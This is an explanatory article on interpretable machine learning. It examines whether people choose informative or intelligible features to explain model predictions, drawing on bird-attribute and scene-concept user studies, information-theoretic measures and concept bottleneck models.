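# Do people explain model predictions with the most informative features or the most intelligible ones?

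## What makes a feature informative or intelligible

An explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction usually names a few of the features that the prediction depended on. Suppose a model predicts that the bird in a photograph belongs to a particular species of sparrow. One explanation is that the bird is small and shaped like a sparrow, which anyone can follow but which fits many other species just as well. Another is that its nape is chestnut, which may identify the species, but only for a reader who knows that the nape is the back of the neck. Researchers have given people choices like this with birds, scenes, data tables, surveys, texts and images, and people have often preferred features other than the ones that carry the most information for the model. How large that difference appears depends on how "informative" and "intelligible" are defined, and each word has several meanings.

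### Features, concepts and attributions

A feature is any input or property that a model's prediction can depend on, such as a column in a table, a word, or a region of an image. A concept is a feature that people have a name for, like "wing colour". People can label concepts by hand, or a model can predict them from the raw input.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one for 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network scored each photograph on 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a simple linear layer predicted the species from those scores. A person who saw that the model had the wing colour wrong could therefore correct it and watch the prediction change. On this task, an ordinary network misclassified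 17.5% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for a bottleneck model that learned concepts and species together and about 24% for versions that learned the two steps separately. The design also doesn't fully guarantee that the model uses the named concepts to predict the label. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes "concept leakage", in which the concept scores carry extra information about the image and the last step relies on that instead.

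Feature attribution needs no special design. It scores each feature by how much it contributed to one prediction. SHAP, a common method, uses a rule from game theory. It adds features to a set one at a time, records the change in the model's expected output when a given feature is added, and averages that change over all possible orders. With p features there are 2^p possible sets, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is intractable in general. The paper also lists cases where the scores mislead, such as when features correlate.

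Giving each feature a single importance score loses information about how features interact, even when the scores are computed exactly. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, consider someone who will call a creature a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether that belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both, and linear importance scores cannot express that the two matter only together.

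### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y whose possible values y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

*What Is a Macrostate?* glosses this as the smallest number of yes-or-no distinctions needed, on average, to specify the value. Gaining information is the same thing as reducing uncertainty, as *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) puts it, and each halving of the possibilities is worth one bit. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the label before one learns the feature X, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

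I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

In an invented example, eight species are equally common, so the starting uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Seven of them share one shape and the eighth has another. Seven times out of eight, learning the shape leaves seven candidates, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The other time, it leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so shape gives 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits of information.

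Nape colour splits the same species into four pairs. Knowing the colour leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so nape colour gives 2 bits of information. Someone who knows only the shape will guess the species correctly a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for someone who knows only the nape colour.

Now let crown colour (the top of the head) always match nape colour. On its own it also gives 2 bits, but a person who has already seen the nape learns nothing more from the crown. The quantity that captures this is conditional mutual information,

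I(Y; X | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, X)

where Z is what one knows already. Fleuret (2004), in *Fast Binary Feature Selection with Conditional Mutual Information*, used it to build a selection method that compares every candidate with each feature already picked and drops near-duplicates, however strong they are individually. Ranking features one by one does badly here. In Fleuret's face-detection task it would fill the list with edges around the eyebrows and mouth.

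| Feature | How it divides the eight species | Bits on its own | Bits added after nape colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 7 and 1 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Nape colour | 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 2 | – |
| Crown colour | the same pairs as nape colour | 2 | 0 |

Shape adds 0.25 bits because it separates the two birds in one of the four pairs. Shape is the weakest feature on its own, but a person who picks it with nape colour gets a more informative pair than one who picks the two top-scoring features.

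These figures are also averages over all eight species. For the one bird with the odd shape, shape alone identifies the species, so it provides the full 3 bits. Explanations concern single predictions, so shape is an excellent feature to cite for that bird, even though it comes last in the table.

### Informative about what, and for whom

Everything so far concerned the true species. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses the same measure, the mutual information between a set of concepts and the label, to choose among 28 attributes of real birds, such as shape, nape colour and crown colour. It gives belly colour and wing colour as an example of redundancy, since each may matter, but they occur together so often that one may be enough.

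An explanation of a prediction should describe the model, however, and a model can be wrong. Suppose a badly trained model for the eight invented species uses only shape. It outputs the eighth species when it detects the odd shape and one fixed species otherwise. Nape colour still gives 2 bits about the true species, but only 0.29 bits about this model's output. Shape gives 0.54 bits about the output, which is all the information the output contains. The method in *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) picks, for each input, a fixed number of features with the highest mutual information with the model's response, without using the true label.

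A feature can be very informative about a model's output without influencing it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Computing Shapley values in a way that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit. Keeping the correlations gave it some, because it correlates with features the model uses.

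They defend both calculations, for different purposes. In a test on loan data, hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell far more with the ranking that ignored correlations. In a test on gene data, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, the ranking that kept correlations found more of the 40. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which features the model uses, while a biologist looking for causes may not care which of several correlated genes the model used.

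An explanation is "faithful" if it reflects what in fact drove the prediction. A feature can have high mutual information with the output without having driven it. For example, if a bird model uses only crown colour, and nape colour always matches crown colour, then nape colour gives exactly as much information about the model's answers. Researchers who study text models test more directly whether a model used particular words, by deleting those words (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those words (sufficiency) and measuring how the prediction changes.

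Whether a feature helps a human listener is a separate matter, because that depends on what the listener already knows. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) give an example in which Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. The answer works because Bob can infer that she spent time outdoors in the sun. It works much less well if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, and it may fail if he already knew about the trip. Harding and colleagues model the listener as assigning a probability to each causal story that could have produced the fact, then ruling out the stories that the answer excludes.

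A birdwatcher who has seen the bird's nape and narrowed the field to two species gains nothing from hearing about the nape again. If one of the two is the odd-shaped bird, hearing about the shape gives the birdwatcher a full bit of information. A listener who doesn't know the word "nape" learns little or nothing from its colour until someone explains the term. Barker and colleagues note that their measure shows how informative a set of attributes is for the model, and that the result might differ if people did the classifying.

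### Parts of intelligibility

"Intelligible" is at least as vague a word. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, reviewed 106 papers that used the phrase "interpretable features" or an equivalent, and found that only 30 gave a definition or measure, however brief. Seven of those defined interpretable features as ones that humans select or engineer, or ones similar to those humans select. Under that definition, any feature people choose counts as intelligible, so no experiment could show that people choose unintelligible ones.

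A feature is intelligible only if the reader knows what its name refers to. Many people don't know the word "nape", and nearly everyone would need to be told that a database code such as "M_miss_DOB" means the mother's date of birth is missing. Even a familiar word can be unclear as the name of a feature. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two reasons for refusing a loan, low "income" and low "character". Both are everyday words, but only income has an obvious meaning as an entry in a table.

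A reader may also want to see or check the feature. In a photograph taken from the front, the nape is hidden, so the reader cannot check its colour. Zytek and colleagues saw the same problem among security analysts, who found the original network logs more useful than summary features computed from them, and among surgeons, who found an average heart rate more meaningful when shown with the full trace.

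A feature's intelligibility also depends on whether people can see why it would help predict the outcome. Zytek and colleagues worked with child-welfare screeners who received a risk score from a model with more than 400 features, all hand-made and in plain language. One feature was that both parents' dates of birth were missing, and the model counted it as lowering the risk. A screener understood the feature but could not imagine why it would be protective. Rossberg and colleagues include both kinds of understanding in their definition: knowing what a feature means and how it is measured, and seeing why it would be a reasonable input for predicting the outcome. Their questionnaire measures how well people think they understand a feature, not whether they do. The answers apply only to the audience surveyed, since an ornithologist and a casual park visitor would rate "nape colour" very differently.

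A feature's link to the outcome matters to both its informativeness and its intelligibility. Someone who sees why a feature bears on the species holds a belief about how informative it is, and that belief can be false. Zytek and colleagues point out that some features look as if they should correlate with the outcome but have no predictive power, while others predict well through a coincidence that no user would guess. So people may pass over an informative feature because they do not know the word, cannot check the feature, or wrongly think it irrelevant. A one-line definition would explain the word but would not correct the mistaken belief.

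### Few reasons, and different ways of asking for them

People also explain events selectively. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), the source of the eight-legged spider example, surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. According to Miller, people hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes endless number to explain why one thing happened rather than another.

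In Miller's example, an imaginary program classifies images of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Asked why an image shows a spider and not a beetle, it answers that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. If the four kinds were equally common, the number of legs would give only 0.81 bits of information about the kind, because beetles, bees and flies all have six, while the number of wings would give 1.5 bits. Yet either feature is enough to tell a spider from a beetle. Legs would not help explain why an image shows a bee and not a fly, but the wings or the stinger would. A person who cites a feature with a low average score may therefore have a particular alternative in mind, and if an experiment does not state the alternative, people have to supply their own.

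How people are asked for features also affects which ones they choose. When they select from a list, ticking another feature takes almost no effort, and they may skip unfamiliar terms without considering them. Rating features one at a time doesn't account for redundancy, so nape colour and crown colour would deserve the same high rating even though nobody needs both. People who highlight words in a text usually already have the label, so they mark what seems to support it, and the amount they mark varies from a single telling phrase to every relevant sentence. When people must choose between two explanations, their choice doesn't show whether they think either is good, and it can depend on length and wording as well as the features.

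In a revealing task, a person uncovers parts of an image until a partner can recognise what it shows. If the partner can't, the person immediately has evidence that they chose badly. Someone who ticks "shape" on a questionnaire might well uncover the nape first if the partner had to name the species.

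## Which attributes people chose for identifying birds

The most direct test of whether people choose informative features is a questionnaire about birds. Barker and colleagues recruited 30 people in the United States through the paid-study website Prolific. They showed each person 30 photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), the 200-species dataset that Koh and colleagues had used. Each photograph came with a list of 28 attributes, such as size, bill length and nape colour, and the question "Which concepts are relevant for predicting the species of bird from this image?" Participants could tick as many attributes as they liked. They earned $8 an hour, or up to $9 with a bonus meant to encourage good selections. Their 900 sets of selections form a public dataset called CUB-Sel.

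Barker and colleagues gave a model only the attributes that a person had ticked and recorded how often it predicted the right species. They call the result "human accuracy", although only the model classified the birds.

### A model that accepts any set of attributes

An ordinary concept bottleneck model needs a score for every concept it was trained on. Training a new model for each set of ticked attributes would be impractical, since 28 attributes can form about 268 million sets. Barker and colleagues instead trained one model, which they call a selective concept model, that can predict from any of these sets.

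The first stage scores the photograph on the same 112 yes-or-no values as Koh and colleagues' model, such as "brown nape". Barker and colleagues group these values into the 28 attributes. A small network then predicts the species from the scores. During its training, a mask keeps a random number of attributes, from 1 to 28, chosen at random, and sets the scores of the others to zero, so that the network is trained on sets of every size.

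Setting a score to zero creates an ambiguity, because zero is also the score for a value that the bird doesn't have. Barker and colleagues remove the ambiguity by giving the network the mask as well as the scores:

c̃ = [c ⊙ m, m]

Here c is the list of scores, m is the mask, a list with a 1 for each selected attribute and a 0 for each hidden one, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If three attributes have the scores 0, 1 and 1, and the mask is 1, 0, 1, the network receives 0, 0, 1 followed by 1, 0, 1. The first zero means that the bird lacks the first attribute, and the second means that the second attribute is hidden.

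### How the algorithm chooses a set

The ideal set of attributes of a given size has the highest mutual information with the species. The starting uncertainty about the species is the same for every set, so the ideal set is the one that leaves the least uncertainty. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Barker and colleagues use the model's predicted ones and look for the set with the lowest output entropy, H(Ŷ | C), where Ŷ is the predicted species. The two searches are equivalent only if the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the method needs a well-trained model.

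There are 376,740 possible sets of just six attributes, so the algorithm doesn't test them all. Forward selection starts with no attributes, tries each one alone, keeps the one that gives the lowest entropy, and then tries adding each of the others. Backward elimination starts with all 28 and repeatedly drops the attribute whose removal leaves the lowest entropy. Either search takes a few hundred predictions.

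Backward elimination did much better. With six attributes, it reached 76.1% accuracy according to the paper's text, or 75.5% according to its results table. Both figures are at least as high as the model's 75.3% with all 28 attributes. Forward selection reached 62.6%, which Barker and colleagues explain by saying that it is greedier. A likely reason for the difference is that backward elimination starts with the model's best-informed prediction and tends to preserve it, whereas forward selection can pick an attribute early that makes the model confident about the wrong bird.

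The algorithm runs separately for each photograph, so it could use an unusual bill to identify one bird and an unusual wing colour to identify another. This is how a single attribute could identify 22.4% of the birds. It also gave the algorithm a large advantage over the participants, because it could look up the model's scores on all 28 attributes and check the model's confidence with each candidate set. The participants had only the photograph and whatever they knew about birds. A more modest test is whether people did better than chance.

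### People's sets did worse than random sets

At every set size that Barker and colleagues list, the model was less accurate with the attributes people chose than with attributes drawn at random.

| Number of attributes | Backward elimination | Forward selection | Random sets | People's sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 16.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 46.4% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 62.6% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
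| 12 | 75.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% | 53.0% |

Twelve attributes chosen by people helped the model slightly less than six random ones. The gap is clearest in the larger sets. With three attributes, the difference of 8 points is about as large as the standard deviations (6 points for people's sets and 7 for random ones). Those standard deviations come from repeating the computation with three random seeds, so they don't include the uncertainty from asking only 30 people. Since participants decided how many boxes to tick, each row of the last column covers different sets among the 900, from different people and photographs. The zero in the first row may be based on very few sets.

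Participants often ticked "shape" and "bill length", which the algorithm seldom selected. They rarely ticked "nape colour" or "under tail colour", and some said they had struggled to understand these terms.

They also disagreed with one another. When several people saw the same photograph, their sets differed by an average of 9.6 attributes. In one example, the first person ticked size, shape, head pattern, wing colour and eye colour, the second ticked nine attributes, including tail shape and belly colour, and the third ticked six that had nothing to do with colour. Only size appeared in all three lists. Counting the attributes that only one member of each pair ticked, the three pairs differ by 7, 8 and 13, or 9.3 on average. Three people ticking five, nine and six boxes at random would differ by about 10.3 on average. Barker and colleagues picked this single example to illustrate disagreement,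 but it shows that an overall preference for "shape" can coexist with very little agreement about a particular bird.

### How a chosen set can be worse than a random one

Barker and colleagues attribute the result to people preferring generic concepts, which are easier to understand, over specific ones that help the model more. Ignorance about birds would not be enough to produce it, because people who ticked boxes with no idea of what was informative would match the random sets on average. To score below those sets, people must have favoured attributes that are less informative than the typical one on the list. The way researchers prepared the data may explain why the popular attributes were so uninformative, though this is an inference, because nobody appears to have rescored the 900 sets to check it.

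Paid workers without expertise in birds marked 312 yes-or-no values for each photograph in the original dataset. These labels are noisy. Koh and colleagues point out that one worker might call a belly red and another rufous, a reddish brown. So they gave every bird of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote within that species. They then dropped any value that applied to fewer than ten species, which left the 112 values that Barker and colleagues used.

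That filter affected the 28 attributes very unevenly. The list of surviving values in PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for concept-based models, allows a count:

| Attribute | Original values | Values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 14 | 2 (duck-like, perching-like) |
| Eye colour | 14 | 1 (black) |
| Head pattern | 11 | 2 (eyebrow, plain) |
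| Tail shape | 6 | 1 (notched) |
| Bill length | 3 | 2 (shorter than the head, about the same) |
| Under tail colour | 15 | 5 |
| Nape colour | 15 | 6 |

People have good reason to tick "shape" for a hummingbird. Only four of the 200 species are hummingbirds, so recognising the shape provides 5.6 bits of information. But "hummingbird-like" is one of the values that the filter removed, so the model's labels can record only that the bird is neither duck-like nor perching-like, which is presumably also true of woodpeckers. The person's "shape" is therefore a much more detailed attribute than the model's.

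*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) reports other signs of this mismatch. Annotators who labeled CUB birds with probabilities instead of yes or no gave a substantial share of the probability to values that the filter had removed.

The number of surviving values limits how many species an attribute can separate. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Shape now has three outcomes (duck-like, perching-like or neither), so it can supply at most 1.6 bits. Size has four outcomes and bill length has three. The three attributes allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, so a model that guessed one species for each combination could be right about at most 36 of the 200 species, or 18%. That is close to the 18.9% that people's sets of three achieved, but the match may be a coincidence, since people ticked many other combinations.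 The limit is also only approximate, because the model receives graded scores, which can carry more information than a yes or no.

Random selection was a stronger competitor than it sounds, because 13 of the 28 attributes were detailed colour attributes with five or six surviving values each. Nape colour, for example, has at least seven outcomes, one for each of the six colours and one for none of them, and more if a species can have two colours. A random set of six attributes contains about 2.8 of these colour attributes on average, while the person in the example who ticked only size, shape and pattern attributes had none.

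Some attribute values are also too common to help much with identification. In *DiConStruct* (2024), which uses the same birds to test a method for explaining opaque models, black eyes have a prevalence of 84%. If each species had a fixed eye colour, learning whether a bird's eyes are black would provide only 0.64 bits of information. The rules that a model learned in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describe both the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross as having black eyes, a bill about as long as the head, and a solid-coloured breast, back and belly. A person could tick all five attributes and still not be able to tell the two species apart. Throat colour would separate them, since one has a white throat and the other a black one.

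Overlap between the attributes makes this worse. The dataset contains 25 warblers and 21 sparrows, many of them small birds with short bills. According to *DiConStruct*, 77% of the warblers are perching-like, compared with 45% of the other birds; 75% have a bill shorter than the head, compared with 53%; and 73% have an all-purpose bill, compared with 34%. These traits tend to occur together, so a person who selects shape, size, bill length and bill shape is largely repeating the same information and may still leave dozens of candidates.

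The model may also have been trained on fewer of the kinds of sets people like. Its training used random masks, and only about one in 400 random sets of six contains no colour attribute. Barker and colleagues note that training works best when the masks resemble the sets the model will later receive. They had no data on people's choices when they trained it, so they made every set of a given size equally likely.

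Shape can still be a good clue. *Interpretable by Design* (2022) describes a method that identifies a bird by asking yes-or-no questions, always choosing the one with the highest mutual information given the answers so far. For a great crested flycatcher, the first five answers showed that the bird had a perching-like shape, an all-purpose bill and a yellow belly, but no yellow on its throat or upperparts. That left four likely species, and after nine questions the method gave the right one a probability of 99%. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) presents a faster version of the method, for which the most informative first question was about bill shape.

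The two measures disagree because one counts single yes-or-no answers and the other counts ticks in the questionnaire, each of which can give the model several answers. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, which it does when it splits the species in half. In *DiConStruct*, "perching-like" applies to 49% of the birds, so it is almost ideal. For the same reason, *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the values that vary most are the ones that best predict the species. An algorithm that ranked all 312 original values by variance recovered the standard list of 112. In the questionnaire, however, one tick for "nape colour" gave the model six answers, while one for "shape" gave it two. If each tick had given the model only one answer, people's preference for shape might have looked sensible.

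### Whether people chose what they understood

Barker and colleagues' reading has some direct support, since participants said they found "nape colour" and "under tail colour" hard to understand and seldom ticked them. But the experiment didn't measure intelligibility separately. Participants didn't rate how well they understood each attribute, and Barker and colleagues didn't compare people who had definitions with people who had none. "Nape colour" is both an unfamiliar term and a small detail, while "shape" is a familiar word for a property of the whole bird, so comparing the two can't show whether the wording or the level of detail mattered. The public data would allow a comparison using "belly colour" and "throat colour", which would be more revealing because they describe specific parts in familiar words.

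No reanalysis or replication of CUB-Sel seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the case for other explanations rests on the questionnaire's design and on later studies of the same birds.

One explanation is that people ticked the attributes they could see. They were asked about predicting the species "from this image", and a photograph may hide the nape or the underside of the tail. This did not limit the model, because its training labels gave every bird the typical attributes of its species, visible or not. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared those labels with the original annotators' marks for each photograph and found that they agreed only 82% of the time. Agreement was lower for details often out of view, such as those of the tail, and higher for overall colour and size.

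The concept scores in Barker and colleagues' model matched the species labels 96.6% of the time. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model can get so far above 82% only by using other clues to the species and filling in the attributes that such birds normally have. Such a model could score the colour under the tail correctly even when the tail isn't visible. Participants who left that attribute out may have answered the question well.

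Saralajew and colleagues also trained several classifiers on the annotators' yes-or-no labels of the 112 values for each photograph, and the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. These labels came from one worker per photograph and contain mistakes, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the figure as a strict ceiling. Still, it is about half the accuracy that Barker and colleagues' model reached with six well-chosen attributes and labels fixed by species. The ranking of attributes might well change if informativeness were measured only from what each photograph shows, and attributes that are often hidden would probably drop the most.

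The order of attributes on the form may also have affected people's choices. In the version that Barker and colleagues reproduce, size, shape and bill length are the first three entries, while under tail colour and nape colour are 23rd and 24th. If everyone saw that order, people could have favoured shape and bill length partly because they were near the top. Shuffling the list for each participant would show whether order had an effect.

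The question was also less strict than the standard used to judge the answers. Participants had to say which attributes were relevant to the species. They did not have to find the smallest set that would identify it, or guess which attributes a particular model could use. The question did not discourage them from ticking redundant attributes or name another species to compare against. Someone wondering whether the bird was a duck or a songbird would be right to tick "shape", although shape would not help a model choose among 25 warblers.

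In a later experiment, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 342 people without any particular training to decide whether a bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers chose six attributes themselves, including a warm-coloured eyebrow, a white throat and a striped chest, and reworded some of the dataset's terms to make them clearer. They used only photographs in which all six attributes were clearly visible, and checked the labels by hand.

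Some participants could change any attribute they thought the model had detected wrongly. They changed 33% of the wrong detections and only 5% of the correct ones, so people who are not experts can often recognise small details of a bird when the names are plain and the parts are in view. In the earlier questionnaire, people may have been put off by unfamiliar wording, or they may have avoided hidden parts. The result fits both explanations equally well, because Bogani and colleagues removed both obstacles at once. Their participants also didn't choose the attributes, so the experiment can't show which ones they would have preferred.

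Barker and colleagues acknowledge that experts might choose differently, but it matters more for the below-random result that a model did the classifying. A person who ticks "shape" can use everything they see in the bird's outline, whereas the model got two yes-or-no scores. The result shows that people are poor at choosing inputs for this particular model, which is a problem if they are to customise it. The questionnaire did not test whether they are also poor at choosing clues for another person.

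### Letting people change the set

Barker and colleagues designed selective concept models so that users could change the attributes without retraining, since only the mask changes. A birdwatcher who doesn't know what a nape is could replace that attribute with another, and someone using a model of faces could exclude sex or attractiveness. Excluding an attribute does not remove every trace of it, because other attributes may correlate with it and it has already influenced the network's weights during training.

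Barker and colleagues expect such changes to reduce accuracy. With six attributes, accuracy fell from 75.5% with the algorithm's choices to 42.7% with people's choices, but those people started with a blank list. In practice, Barker and colleagues imagine that the algorithm would suggest a set and the user would adjust it. Swapping one attribute out of six would presumably reduce accuracy much less, especially if another attribute carried nearly the same information, but they left such experiments for future work. In a later method, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, the model makes the choice itself, automatically keeping a few relevant concepts for each input.

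Smaller sets do have an advantage when someone checks the model's work. In one of Barker and colleagues' examples, the model had given a ring-billed gull a dagger-shaped bill. Changing that one attribute to the hooked bill of a seabird corrected the species. Across the dataset, each correction raised accuracy more when the model used fewer attributes, and after a few corrections the small sets gave higher accuracy than the full list.

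These corrections came from a simulated expert who never made a mistake. Bogani and colleagues' participants missed two thirds of the model's errors, and 30 of the 86 people who could change the attributes never did. Attributes that people understand might encourage more of them to try, since they can correct only what they recognise. But if the attributes are size, shape and bill length, there are only 36 combinations, too few to tell 200 species apart even with perfect corrections.

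## Choosing between simpler and more accurate explanations

The people who ticked attributes of birds never saw how much accuracy the model lost because of their choices. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed people a similar loss and then asked how long an explanation they wanted. The loss was in "correctness", or how often the explanation led to the same answer as the model. If the model mistook a bedroom for a hotel room, a correct explanation also had to point to a hotel room.

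Ramaswamy and colleagues experimented with a model that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ran it on photographs whose contents people had already labelled, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from those labels. The regression gives each scene a weighted list of concepts. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, and a stronger penalty leaves a shorter list.

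The instructions to participants used a golf course as an example:

score = 3.71 + (2.61 × grass) + (1.85 × sky) + (1.03 × person) − (1.94 × building) − (1.75 × wall) − (0.87 × road)

Each concept counts as 1 if the photograph shows it and 0 if it doesn't, so a photograph with only grass and sky scores 8.17. One with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for golf course but 5.83 for street, so the explanation predicts street.

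### Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most participants knew little about machine learning. In three of the four groups, each person saw a photograph beside a checklist of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see in the photograph. The screen also showed the weighted lists for four scenes, and the scores changed with every tick. The participant then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted.

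The fourth group saw photographs instead of concepts. For each of the four scenes, they looked at ten that the model had assigned to it, and judged which set the new photograph belonged with. In both versions of the task, letters replaced the scene names, so nobody could answer simply by recognising a kitchen.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation was correct, so anyone who ticked exactly the right concepts would see the highest score next to the model's answer. People in the 32-concept group saw five photographs each instead of ten, because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

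| Explanation | People | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy at predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The third column gives recall, the share of the concepts present in a photograph that people ticked. Recall fell as the lists grew, perhaps partly because people rushed. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with the shortest list and 1.4 with the longest. The longer lists may also have contained concepts that are harder to spot. One list of 32 includes an ashcan, an awning and a pedestal as well as the sky and the floor. Comparing the groups on the same eight concepts would show whether length alone reduced recall, but Ramaswamy and colleagues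 report only one average for each group.

People with 32 concepts missed more of them but predicted the model's output about as accurately, probably because many concepts in a long list have small weights. In one 37-concept explanation of a bedroom, "bed" adds 4.2 to the score and "flower" subtracts 0.1, so overlooking a flower would rarely change which scene scored highest.

The concept groups did slightly better than the group shown examples, but the comparison is weak. Standard deviations ranged from 22 to 30 points, so a difference of 4 or 5 points between groups this small could easily be due to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues also calculated the concept groups' answers, taking the scene that scored highest given the concepts each person ticked, while people shown examples had to choose the scene themselves. The examples group still came close, and took less time. Both kinds of group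 did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

### How much correctness people would give up

In the second part of the study, participants saw explanations of the scene "embassy" at several lengths, and a bar chart of correctness for 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Overall, correctness rose with the number of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants which length they would prefer and why.

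Most participants accepted some loss of correctness to get a shorter explanation, but only 12% chose the shortest option. The most popular length was 16 concepts, chosen by 33%, followed by 8 concepts (28%) and 32 concepts (21%). Only 6% chose the longest option, 64 concepts.

Their written reasons show that they weighed both properties. One person wrote "the lesser, the better". Another chose 16 because the remaining differences in correctness looked small. A third wrote, "Out of all the options, 32 is the most correct". That person may have misread the chart, since 64 was also an option, but was clearly trying to maximise correctness.

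Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations under 32 concepts. This limit rests on people's stated preferences and the drop in recall, since accuracy was the same with 8 concepts as with 32, and no group did the first task with 64. The limit is higher than most people wanted, as 73% chose 16 or fewer concepts.

They contrast the limit with the hundreds of concepts in existing methods, such as the 112 in Koh and colleagues' bird model and the 1,197 in NetDissect, a method that labels parts of a network with concepts. Those are vocabulary sizes, though, and an explanation can be much shorter, using perhaps five of the 1,197 concepts for one photograph. The limit applies most directly to methods that put every concept into one weighted sum, as the bird model does.

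The preferences might also change with the task. Most participants had just spent several minutes ticking boxes, which would make them aware of how much work a longer list takes. A system that detected the concepts itself would spare the reader that work. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults in a model might accept a more complex explanation if it were more correct.

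### Concepts that are harder to detect than the answer

A more correct explanation in this sense is more informative about the model's output, but it isn't necessarily faithful. The regression predicts the output from labels that people gave the photographs, not from what the network detected. Toilets are common in bathrooms, so the label "toilet" would help predict the output "bathroom" even if the network recognised bathrooms by their tiles.

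Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore tested how well a network can detect such concepts. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. They then compared the results with how well the scene model and a concept bottleneck model of birds recognised their classes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used average precision as their measure. When a classifier ranks photographs by how likely they are to show a toilet, average precision is high if the ones that do are near the top. Rare things tend to get lower scores, so the researchers normalised the measure by treating every concept and class as equally rare. They assumed that each occurs in one photograph out of 200 for birds and one out of 365 for scenes.

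| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The normalisation makes the concepts look worse than they would in practice. Precision, the share of flagged photographs that really show the concept, is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of photographs that show the concept, r is the share of those that the classifier flags, and f is the share of other photographs that it flags by mistake. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the birds with brown wings and 20% of the rest. If half of all birds have brown wings, its precision is 80%. If only one in 200 does, its precision is 2%. So classifiers with a median of 2.3% could still be useful on ordinary photographs.

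There is still a real gap between concepts and classes. At that rarity, a classifier that finds 80% of the true cases can reach a precision of about 66% only if it wrongly flags no more than one in 500 of the other birds, rather than one in five.

For birds, part of the gap may arise because the species score comes from a model trained on birds, while the concept scores come from a network trained on general photographs. This concern is weaker for scenes, because Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with features from a scene model and found no significant difference.

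They also checked whether explanations at least use the easier concepts. For ten random scenes, they took the five most important concepts according to interpretable basis decomposition, which splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concepts. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself. For "bathroom" (43.3%), all five were harder, ranging from "toilet" (39.9%) to "screen door" (9.6%). But some concepts were much easier than their scene, such as "tennis court" (74.0%) for a performance arena (38.8%).

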